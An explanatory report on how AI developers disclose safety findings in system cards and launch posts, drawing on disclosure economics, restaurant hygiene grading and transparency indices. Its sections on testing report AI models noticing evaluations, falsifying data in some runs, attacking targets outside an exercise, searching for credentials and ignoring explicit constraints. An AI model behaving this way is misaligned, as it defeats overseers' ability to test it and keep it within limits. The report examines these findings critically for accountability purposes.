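# How AI Developers Report Safety Findings When They Release Products

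## What developers publish when they release a model

A company that releases a new AI model publishes several documents with it. Some present the product to buyers, while others report what the company found when it tested the model for dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and what safeguards it added. Company staff run most of these tests on a product their employer is about to sell, and outsiders can rarely repeat them. Regulators, customers and investors still read the results because they often have little other information about a new model.

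Two releases from 2026 illustrate current practice. Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

### The release package

A launch post is a company's announcement of a model to users and customers, usually on a web page. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* opens with price and performance, followed by about two dozen testimonials from firms that had early access, then a few paragraphs on safety and on alignment, meaning how well a model's conduct matches what its developer intends. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, the launch text on its developer forum, calls Astra "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world". Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* repeats the phrase and attributes it to OpenAI.

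Most launch posts also include a table or charts of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The Astra post, as 9to5Google quoted it, gave scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzle environments). Such scores depend on how the test was set up, so the footnotes can matter as much as the scores. For one of its charts, Anthropic notes that its own staff ran the benchmark and that the older Opus 4.8 took over wherever a safety filter blocked Opus 5, so the score partly reflects Opus 4.8's performance.

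Developers put their findings on danger in a safety report, a general term for several kinds of document. A model card is a short standard document on a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is longer and covers risk tests, safeguards and the reasons for releasing the model. The word "system" matters because the same model can be released to the public with different safeguards around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms. Fable is open to general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain work in biology and cybersecurity.

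These reports have grown long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages, and a good part of it covers the same ground as the launch post, with dozens of scores for coding, office work and science. For Astra, OpenAI published a third document in addition to the launch post and system card. The *Safety overview* (2026) is a seven-point summary that matches the opening of the full card nearly word for word. However, under the point on alignment, the card now includes a sentence, missing from the overview, that directs readers to the limits of the evidence, including Astra's ability to notice that it is being tested.

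Other developers divide the material differently. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight release documents from four companies. It describes Google DeepMind's set for Gemini 3 Pro as a short model card, a separate report on severe risks and a supplement on methods. Meta put its case for Muse Spark into one large report, which gives the risk before and after safeguards. For its Copilot products, Microsoft publishes "transparency notes", which *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) treats as system cards under another name.

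A developer's safety report is based on its safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. The framework defines the terms used in the system card's conclusions, so readers need to know OpenAI's framework to understand what the company is admitting when a card uses the word "Critical". Under its policy, Anthropic also regularly publishes a Risk Report covering all its models together. Anthropic explains that each system card discusses how the new model changes that overall assessment, so the card alone gives only part of the argument.

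Developers also revise system cards after launch. OpenAI added a change log to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) within a week. On 9 September it expanded the passage on the limits of its alignment tests and removed a comparison chart that it thought confusing. On 22 September it corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had produced. It also added appendices on other products, so one address now holds reports on several releases. Some of Anthropic's changes to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 are trivial, such as changing a score by a tenth of a point. In a more significant change, Anthropic corrected its restatement of an earlier promise from "all future models" above a certain capability to the narrower original wording, "all future frontier models".

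A system card may also rely on earlier cards. OpenAI published its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* on 11 December 2025, the same day as the GPT-5.2 launch post. The update describes the safeguards as largely the same as those in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so readers need all three cards for the full account.

### Where the documents came from

Margaret Mitchell and co-authors proposed the model card in a paper that circulated in 2018 and appeared at a conference in 2019. The card was meant to be a short document, similar to a product label, that would accompany any trained model and describe its intended use, evaluation data and ethical considerations. Most models at the time did one narrow job.

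A system card covers more than the model. Meta argued for this approach in 2022. As Sidhpurwala and colleagues summarise the argument, risk arises from how data, model and product interact, so documenting the model alone will miss much of it. Meta's own cards explained to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. OpenAI used the name for a different kind of document, the GPT-4 System Card of March 2023, and today's reports descend directly from it. According to Samadi, OpenAI described there the dangers that testers had found and admitted that its countermeasures were limited and in some cases brittle. The card had no formal thresholds, which came with later cards. By 2025, Anthropic's card for Claude 4 had reached 124 pages.

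Governments then asked companies to commit to publishing safety reports, which some already did. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. One commitment was to publish reports for all significant new public releases of models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time. The reports were to include the company's safety evaluations, covering dangerous capabilities as far as responsible disclosure allowed, as well as significant limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. The text set no deadline, so a company could publish weeks after a launch and still claim to have met the commitment.

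The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at the Seoul summit in May 2024, dealt mainly with safety frameworks. The companies agreed to publish one before the next summit, in France, and to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. They also promised to be publicly transparent about how they did this, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. In such cases they were to share more detail with trusted parties, including their home governments. The exception is broad, and each company decides for itself when it applies. The commitments also do not explicitly require a report for every model, so the 2023 promise remained more specific on that point. Companies have since published some reports late and others not at all,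 and laws in California and the European Union now impose their own duties.

### The vocabulary of testing

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. It may use automated tasks, "red-teaming", in which experts try to draw out harmful help, or an uplift trial, which compares what people achieve with and without the model. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran only automated tests on chemical and biological risk. In one, the model scored 0.59 on multiple-choice virology questions that included images, while human experts had averaged 0.221. Anthropic had decided in advance that a score at or above the expert average would count as notable, so it could not have chosen the threshold to suit the result. However, a high score on exam-style questions does not by itself show the ability to make a weapon.

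Companies use risk thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger protection. Each threshold is a level of capability defined in the company's safety framework. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one. Test scores alone don't determine whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities as a precaution, while acknowledging that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model has them. Opus 5 matched or slightly outperformed the older Mythos 5 on automated tests for CB-2, but Anthropic still judged it the weaker model and below the threshold. It cited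 a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours to plan a protein-design campaign. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on its first attempt and none on its second. Three runs are weak evidence for such an important conclusion, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has not done the experiment at scale.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools, extra training and repeated tries. Without enough of it, a dangerous model can look harmless. Anthropic therefore ran its biological tests on several versions of Opus 5, including a "helpful-only" version without the training to refuse harmful requests, and reported the highest score for each test. In its test of political influence campaigns, the helpful-only version earned 23.5 and 26 points out of 32 in two simulated campaigns, one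 to depress voter turnout and one to inflame social divisions. The finished model refused to take part, but a user who learns how to get around that safeguard will have access to the capability underneath. Elicitation is never complete, and Samadi notes that OpenAI warned in its card for the o1 model that its results were a lower bound on the risk.

A related difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested, which can make it behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. In one set of simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in Astra's written reasoning in 9.6% of cases, up from 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

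Third-party evaluation means testing or review by an organisation other than the developer. Its results depend heavily on the access the developer grants. Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra, with fast access and visible reasoning for two of them. In one task Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, about half of Apollo's samples included a remark by Astra that it might be under evaluation, and Apollo concluded in the summary OpenAI printed that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence either way.

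### Claim, result, method and outside check

These documents may contain four kinds of information. A claim is a statement about the model, such as that it is safer than the last one. A result is what a test produced, ideally a number with a comparison. The method is how the testers obtained the result, described in enough detail for a specialist to find fault with it. An outside check is evidence from someone who does not work for the developer. Launch posts consist largely of claims and selected results. Methods and outside checks, if a company offers them at all, tend to be in the card.

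In the launch post for Opus 5, Anthropic describes the model as "our safest model yet in terms of avoiding reckless actions". In the system card, Anthropic also reports that reckless behaviour is well down, but adds that Opus 5 "ignores explicit constraints slightly more than Mythos 5". Both statements can be true because they concern different behaviours. Of these two findings, the post includes only the one on which the new model does better. A customer who plans to give the model written rules, such as never to touch a certain database, would want to know the other.

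The claim that Astra is the most aligned model in the world can be followed through all four stages. One result behind it comes from a simulation in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, received 73. OpenAI reported this in the safety overview as "roughly half as many flags", but mentioned only in the card that one category, searching for login credentials, became more frequent. The result supports a claim that Astra improved on OpenAI's earlier model, but it doesn't show how Astra ranks against other companies' models.

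OpenAI took past tasks from employees who had used Codex, its coding tool, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had both models write a new ending. Another language model simulated the computer tools, and an automated monitor rated the severity of the outcome from 0 to 4. The simulation was fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real ending from a pair, it chose the simulated Astra ending 42.6% of the time, where 50% would have meant that it could not tell them apart. But the simulation covered only OpenAI's own staff, and the company regards the figures more as a guide to risk inside the firm than as a direct measure of safety for the public.

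An outsider could not repeat that count without OpenAI's internal records. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, instead tested a related question, whether Astra stays within its assignment when a simulated hacking exercise is too hard. According to the institute's findings in the card, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute could not yet tell how much Astra's behaviour was due to suspecting that it was in a simulation.

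## Theory and experiments on whether voluntary disclosure informs

Few customers can run a simulated hacking exercise on a new model, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Astra, so most rely on what the developer chose to publish. Economists have long studied markets in which sellers know more about a product than buyers do, and some of their early results were surprisingly favourable to voluntary disclosure.

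### Why silence should unravel

The central argument appears in Sanford Grossman's 1981 paper on warranties and product quality and in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In the basic version, a seller can stay silent but cannot lie, because buyers can check anything the seller discloses. Buyers know that a seller with good news would want to share it, so they take silence as a sign of bad news. Economists call the result unravelling, because the sellers with the best news disclose first, then those with the best news among the sellers still silent, and so on.

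Suppose five AI developers have models with safety quality of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. Each knows its own number and can prove it at no cost. Buyers pay more for safety, and they value each silent developer's model at the average for all silent developers. If nobody discloses, that average is 60, so the developers at 100 and 80 gain by publishing. The average of the remaining three is then 40, so the developer at 60 publishes too. The average then falls to 30, so the developer at 40 publishes. The developer at 20 gains nothing by publishing, but buyers can work out its number from its silence, so they learn all five numbers without any law requiring disclosure.

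The result depends on how buyers interpret silence. Suppose half of them don't ask why a developer is silent and value any silent model at 60, the average of all five models. The table gives the average price of a silent model at each step.

| Developers still silent | Silence fetches, if all buyers are sceptical | Who then publishes | Silence fetches, if half the buyers are naive | Who then publishes |
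|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 | 60 | 100 and 80 | 60 | 100 and 80 |
| 60, 40, 20 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 40, 20 | 30 | 40 | 45 | Nobody |
| 20 | 20 | Nobody | | |

If half the buyers are naive, the process stops at the third step. Sceptical buyers value a silent developer's model at 30 and naive buyers value it at 60, so it sells for 45, and the developer whose model is worth 40 would lose 5 by publishing. The developer whose model is worth 20 gains the most, because it receives more than twice that amount. A naive share just above one third would be enough to stop the process here, because with a share of *n* the price is 30 + 30*n*, which exceeds 40 once *n* is greater than one third.

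### Conditions that AI safety reports do not meet

Unravelling also depends on buyers being able to check the numbers. If they cannot, the developer at 20 can claim 100, and buyers learn no more from a published number than from silence. Much of a system card is neither fully checkable nor completely uncheckable. Nobody outside OpenAI can recount the flags in its Astra simulation, but a company that invented the count would risk being exposed by its own staff. Lying is therefore dangerous, and a developer that wants to mislead can do so more safely using only true statements.

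A developer can mislead readers with accurate results by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose a model has an even chance of passing any given safety test, and the developer runs ten independent tests and publishes only three passes. The chance of getting at least three passes is about 95%, so the developer can almost always report a perfect record for this mediocre model. A reader who believed that the developer had run only those three tests would put the chance of such a record at one in eight. A specialist could repeat all three results, and the reader would still have the wrong impression of the model. To interpret the three passes, the reader needs to know how many tests the developer ran.

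Disclosure also has drawbacks. A detailed account of a biological test might help someone make a weapon, and a full description of methods might help a competitor. Suppose publishing lowers each of the five developers' payoffs by 15 points. The developer at 60 still publishes, because it keeps 45 and would get only 40 by staying silent. The developer at 40 would keep 25 by publishing but gets 30 by staying silent, so it doesn't publish, even though every buyer is sceptical. The Seoul commitments allow companies to withhold information on both grounds, and an outsider usually can't tell whether a company left something out to protect the public or to hide a poor result.

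Finally, the developer may not know how safe its model is. It may not have run a test, or the model may have noticed the test and behaved unusually well. Suppose each of the five developers has a 50% chance of having tested its model, and buyers can't tell which ones have. If the developers at 40 and 20 hide their results whenever they have them, most silent developers will have no results to report. Buyers who reason perfectly will then value a silent developer's model at about 51, so the developer at 40 gains by staying silent. This gives developers a reason to be vague about which tests they ran. A list of tests published in advance would remove much of that advantage, because readers would know which results were missing.

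Given these obstacles, one would expect developers to disclose some of their findings but far from all of them. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the major companies want to avoid very low rankings but lack incentives to be highly transparent.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists use "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make without expense or penalty and that listeners cannot check. OpenAI's "most aligned" claim for Astra comes close to this, since any developer could write the same about its own product. Cheap talk can still inform when speaker and listener want the same thing. For example, a developer and its customers may both avoid trouble if the developer warns them about a fault in its coding tool.

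A developer's admissions about its own product are more credible than its praise. Anthropic, for example, had little reason to invent the unflattering comparison with Mythos 5 in its card for Opus 5. However, a developer might admit small faults to make the rest of its report more convincing, so one candid passage doesn't show that the rest is reliable.

A costly signal is an action that a seller with a poor product would find too expensive to copy. Delaying a release may be one. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth 30 to any developer, and a month's delay for outside testing costs a developer with a safe model 20 in lost sales. The same delay costs a developer with an unsafe model 40, because the testers would probably find the problem and publish it. Only the developer with the safe model delays, so buyers can infer from the delay that the model is safe. If the delay cost both developers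 20, both would delay, and buyers couldn't use it to tell them apart.

The length of a delay therefore matters less than what happens during it, because a month of simply waiting hurts safe and unsafe developers about equally. Companies also delay products when the products are unfinished or computing capacity is short, and they may prefer to give safety as the reason. A delay can even be bad news if it means testers found something serious.

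Warranties, the subject of Grossman's paper, are informative in a similar way. A promise to pay for any harm costs more for a developer whose model causes more of it, so making the promise suggests that the developer expects little harm. The promise is less informative about catastrophes, since the damage could exceed what the company could pay.

### A laboratory test of silence

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the unravelling argument with a simple game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted. If the argument were right, senders would disclose nearly everything.

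Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Jin and colleagues also asked senders and receivers about their beliefs. Senders withheld more when they expected to gain more from the receiver's reaction to silence, and on average they predicted those reactions accurately. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information. In terms of the worked example, enough receivers placed too high a value on silence to make withholding worthwhile.

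The lack of scepticism appeared "in the absence of repeated feedback". This condition matters for AI because customers get feedback on some risks much sooner than on others. A company that buys a coding model may find out within weeks whether it deletes files without permission. The company will probably never learn how much the model could have helped someone plan a biological attack, so it has little chance to correct any wrong conclusion it drew from missing information in that part of the report. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when a company doesn't disclose something.

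This kind of game is simpler than the market for AI models, where buyers can use reputations, press coverage and rival products to judge a model. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people misinterpret nondisclosure than of how often they do so when choosing an AI system.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

The most influential study of disclosure in a real market is probably Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, published in 2003. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens, and a month later county supervisors voted for hygiene grade cards. From 16 January 1998, inspectors issued a card after each inspection. It showed an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for the 80s, a C for the 70s, and the score itself for anything below 70. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but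 restaurants had not had to show customers the results.

Each city in the county decided whether to make restaurants display the card. In cities that had not yet adopted the rule, restaurants received the same card from the same inspectors but could choose whether to display it, so Jin and Leslie could compare compulsory with voluntary disclosure. They used inspection scores and quarterly revenue for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998, and controlled for lasting differences between restaurants and two changes in the scoring rules.

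Restaurants' hygiene scores rose by 4.40 points (5.3%) where displaying grade cards was compulsory and by 3.25 points (3.9%) where it was voluntary. Jin and Leslie did not treat the small difference as strong evidence for or against unravelling, even though it appears to support it. Restaurants in the voluntary cities may have been preparing for compulsory display, which they expected soon. By the end of 1998, 80% of the restaurants were in cities that had made display compulsory.

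Revenue data provide further evidence of how customers interpreted a missing card. Before 1998, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Compulsory display raised revenue at A restaurants by 5.7%, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average one. Revenue rose by about 0.7% at B restaurants and fell by about 1% at C restaurants. Under voluntary display, A restaurants gained only 3.3%, and Jin and Leslie could not statistically distinguish the effects at B and C restaurants from the effect at A restaurants.

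They suggest that press coverage was responsible. Reporters had stressed that display was compulsory without explaining that in many cities it was not. Customers who saw no card may have assumed that the inspector had yet to visit, so a restaurant with a B could hide its grade and pass for one not yet inspected. A developer that hides a result can likewise pass for one of the untested developers in the earlier example, because a customer who finds no result for a particular danger in a system card may assume that nobody has run the test.

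The cards seem to have affected the inspectors as well. Without cards, the scores formed a smooth curve. Once inspectors began issuing them, a large spike appeared at 90, the lowest score for an A, and a smaller one at 80. Jin and Leslie think inspectors most likely overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of the higher grade. A change in marking also moved scores more than the cards did. In July 1997 the county dropped the inspectors' subjective overall rating, and average scores rose by 8.09 points, presumably without any change in hygiene. AI developers have more at stake than a county inspector when a result falls near a threshold, because they are marking their own product.

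Lenient marking could explain the higher scores, so Jin and Leslie examined hospital admissions for food-borne illness, which inspectors did not control. They estimated that compulsory cards reduced these admissions by about 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have adopted restaurant grading since the study appeared. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

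Ho and colleagues found that the evidence does not support the 20% figure. They extended the hospital records from five years to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked around 1994 and were already falling when grading started. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties, they estimated nearly identical effects, even though those counties had not changed their grading. The original equation also assumed that admissions for food-borne illness and for other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues removed that assumption and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the effect disappeared.

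In a reply with the same main title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion that admissions fell relative to the rest of California. But they reported that the fall was pronounced only relative to the centre and north of the state, and was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. In response, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) asked in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* whether one county's cards could have cut illness by 20% across all of Southern California at once.

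That seems unlikely, and the health benefit remains unproven. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, and the grades probably did affect where people ate and how restaurants scored. Without the fall in illness as evidence, however, it is harder to say how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens rather than more lenient inspectors. A similar doubt applies when a developer's safety scores improve from one model to the next and there is no independent measure of harm.

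### When good sellers stay silent

Readers can also be wrong to treat every missing disclosure as bad news. Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced voluntary hygiene grades from A to D for restaurants in 2011. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues used inspection results from 2007 to 2013 and found that only 58% of inspections after the change led to a grade being posted online. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to post, but among restaurants that earned an A, the better ones disclosed less often than the weaker ones.

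Bederson and colleagues think the best explanation is a mixture of signalling and countersignalling. A restaurant that barely earns an A has reason to advertise it, while an excellent one may show confidence by not advertising it. An AI developer with a strong reputation could also show confidence by not reporting its safety findings, but only if customers had some other basis for that reputation. For severe risks, customers often have little besides the developer's own reports.

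Evidence from other markets is mixed. Jin and Leslie cite Chipty and Witte's finding that a free service telling parents about child care quality and prices had no effect on quality. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which report cards led patients to choose better-rated nursing homes, though the effect was minimal. In another, by Dranove and co-authors, report cards on heart surgery reduced social welfare because of how hospitals selected patients. The surgery case is perhaps the closest to AI safety reports, because a developer can similarly improve its published record by choosing easier tests.

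### Expert readers

Most of these studies concern ordinary consumers, whereas the readers of a system card are often engineers, security staff or lawyers. In an early study of such documents, *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan and co-authors interviewed 30 people, including specialists in machine learning or AI ethics and analysts who used models in their work without formal training in the field. The participants thought aloud as they went through standard cards and versions that let them try the model. Crisan and co-authors concluded that non-experts needed more guidance than a standard card gave them, and that wording, warnings and visual cues could help. Interviews can identify where readers get lost but cannot measure whether they trust a card too much. The study also predates today's long reports on catastrophic risk.

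Professional buyers have advantages over a diner looking for a card in a restaurant window. They know which tests are customary and can notice when one is missing. They can also try a model on their own work, and large customers can ask for unpublished results before signing a contract. This should make them more sceptical of silence than the receivers in the laboratory game, at least about faults that appear in everyday use.

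Buyers who are sceptical of silence may do little to help other buyers. In the worked example, two developers still disclosed nothing even though half the buyers interpreted silence correctly. A developer can also satisfy a demanding customer by sharing information under a confidentiality agreement, which removes one of the stronger pressures on it to publish.

Expert buyers may also be unwilling to pay for safety. A diner who picks a dirty restaurant may fall ill, but a firm that licenses a model with weak safeguards against biological misuse would bear only a small part of the harm if someone else used it to make a weapon. The firm's staff may understand the system card perfectly and still choose the model on price and speed. If enough buyers do this, even a developer with an excellent result has little commercial reason to publish it, so unravelling does not begin.

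## Studies that score what developers publish

Commercial pressure to disclose is weak, so companies can largely choose how much they publish. Several research groups have measured this, some by scoring each company against a checklist and others by counting how many products come with safety results. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit working to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on their conduct as well as their documents.

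### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose about their foundation models, which are large general-purpose models on which companies can build many products. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other American universities published it in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. Each edition has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company earns one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. For example, a company earns a point if it tested the model's risks before release and published the results when it released the model.

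Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about misuse. Only five of the 100 deal directly with risk testing, and another five with the model's safeguards, including protection against theft.

Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to each write a report answering every indicator, and seven did. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company said its team was too busy. The researchers wrote reports for six of the remaining companies, using public documents and an AI agent that searched the same material, and left out the rest.

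Two researchers then independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the remaining 138 by discussion. The companies could then respond to their provisional scores. On average, each company clarified, corrected or added to its disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and its score rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

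A company's willingness to engage therefore affects its score at least as much as the choice of coder. The coders disagreed on about 11 indicators per company, and those disagreements could raise or lower a score, whereas the companies' replies mostly raised scores. Searching for documents also introduces error. For the six companies that wrote no report, the AI agent found more relevant information than the researchers on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the researchers found more on an average of eight. A study that used only one of these searches would have marked some published information as missing.

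IBM scored 95, the highest total in any edition. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, came second with 72, and AI21 Labs third with 66. The image company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI shared last place with 14. The average was 40.69.

Companies were much more willing to publish evidence of their models' capabilities than of their risks. Twelve of the 13 published results from capability tests, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM supplied the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI were the only companies to publish evidence on how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits.

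Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that serve both businesses and consumers, possibly because professional buyers ask harder questions. All four business-focused companies also wrote their own reports, which could explain some of the gap but not all of it. They averaged 68 points, while the other three companies that wrote their own reports (Google, OpenAI and Meta) averaged about 36. Seven companies are too few to support a firm conclusion, and Amazon, one of the business-focused four, scored only 39.

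The total score is also a poor measure of safety reporting. Writer scored 72 and OpenAI 35, but OpenAI earned seven points on the ten indicators for risks and model safeguards, while Writer earned four. Writer's lead comes from other indicators, such as those on computing power, where it disclosed everything the index covers and OpenAI disclosed nothing. A customer who wants to know about biological misuse would learn more from OpenAI's documents than from Writer's.

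### How much transparency fell in 2025

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The method changed each time, so the rise and fall may not reflect changes in how open the industry was.

The first two editions used the same indicators but collected information differently. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the researchers scored ten developers in 2023 by searching for public information. About six months later, in 2024, they scored 14 developers by asking companies to submit reports. In response, companies published new information on 16.6 indicators on average. This increased transparency, though companies may have made many of these disclosures only because the researchers asked.

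In 2025 the researchers also changed the indicators. They kept nine of the 100 unchanged, derived 36 from older ones, and wrote 55 from scratch. Some indicators became harder to satisfy. A company could previously earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in general terms, such as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it worked on in the later stages of training. A company that claims outsiders can repeat a test now has to publish the code and prompts.

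The group of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the index for the first time and averaged 21.5 points, while some companies from 2024 dropped out. The scores of the nine companies in both editions fell by only about five or six points on average, so most of the 17-point fall came from the change in companies. The table shows eight of the nine.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
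|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 | Researchers |

Even the smaller fall is hard to interpret, because companies faced stricter questions and cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. Reports written by the researchers scored about half as much as those written by companies, partly because a company can reveal things in its own report that outsiders couldn't have found. But the companies that didn't write reports also seem to be less open overall. On six indicators that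 depend on inherently public material, such as a change log, they averaged 3.5 points, compared with 4.6 for the companies that wrote their own.

Mistral, a French developer, had the largest fall, from 55 to 18, but at least three things changed between its two scores. Mistral stopped writing its own report, the indicators changed, and the researchers scored a different kind of product. Its 2024 entry was an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run, while its 2025 entry, Mistral Medium 3, was closed. The fall is some evidence of Mistral's direction as a business, but it doesn't show whether Mistral became less willing to document a given kind of model.

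The best evidence of a decline comes from comparing a company's answers to the same question in different years. In 2024, AI21 Labs said that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (the small units of text that models process), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Meta had previously disclosed the type and number of chips used in training, but in 2025 it disclosed only the type. It published a list of the kinds of harmful behaviour it tried to prevent in Llama 2, but published neither an equivalent list nor a technical report for Llama 4. OpenAI described in its GPT-4 card how reviewers and automated systems enforced its usage rules, but gave much less detail in its o3 card.

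The new questions probably don't fully explain Meta's fall from 60 to 31. Meta wrote its own report in both years and lost points in every part of the index, while IBM faced the same new questions and gained 31 points. There is good evidence that some large developers withdrew information, but poor evidence that transparency fell by 17 points across the industry.

Companies also gave reasons for not answering. Anthropic said for 27 indicators that the information was proprietary. Google declined to disclose how much computation it used in training because the figure, combined with other details, could help competitors and bad actors reconstruct its methods. These answers earned no points. The researchers did give a point to a company that said it lacked the information and named the firm it depended on for it, and they generally gave one when a contract clearly prohibited disclosure. In other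 cases, the index can penalise a company that has sound reasons for withholding information.

The most recent edition, from December 2025, scored models such as Claude 4, o3 and Grok 3 (Stanford CRFM, 2025). Companies have since replaced all three, so the scores apply to older documents than the 2026 cards for Opus 5 and Astra.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, assesses nine companies using information available up to 3 June. Its 37 indicators cover six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for systems that could match or exceed people), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

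The institute's staff collect evidence on each indicator from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey that they send to the companies. Seven experts in AI research and governance then read the evidence, and each gives companies letter grades in the domains that match their expertise. The experts judge companies against absolute standards and decide for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converts the letters to numbers, averages them within each domain, and averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

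The table gives the overall results and the three domains closest to safety reporting.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ | Yes |
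| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- | No |

The institute's report ranks Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth, but an AFP story published by NDTV swaps the two. The report also gives OpenAI a C in its scorecard and a C+ in one passage of the text. OpenAI's score of 2.28 corresponds to a C, since a C+ begins at 2.3 on the institute's scale.

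Small differences in score can change the headline results. The lowest passing grade, a D-, starts at 0.7. If the reviewers had marked xAI one step higher in one of the six domains, it would have reached about 0.70 and probably passed. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are a hundredth of a point apart, so their order isn't meaningful.

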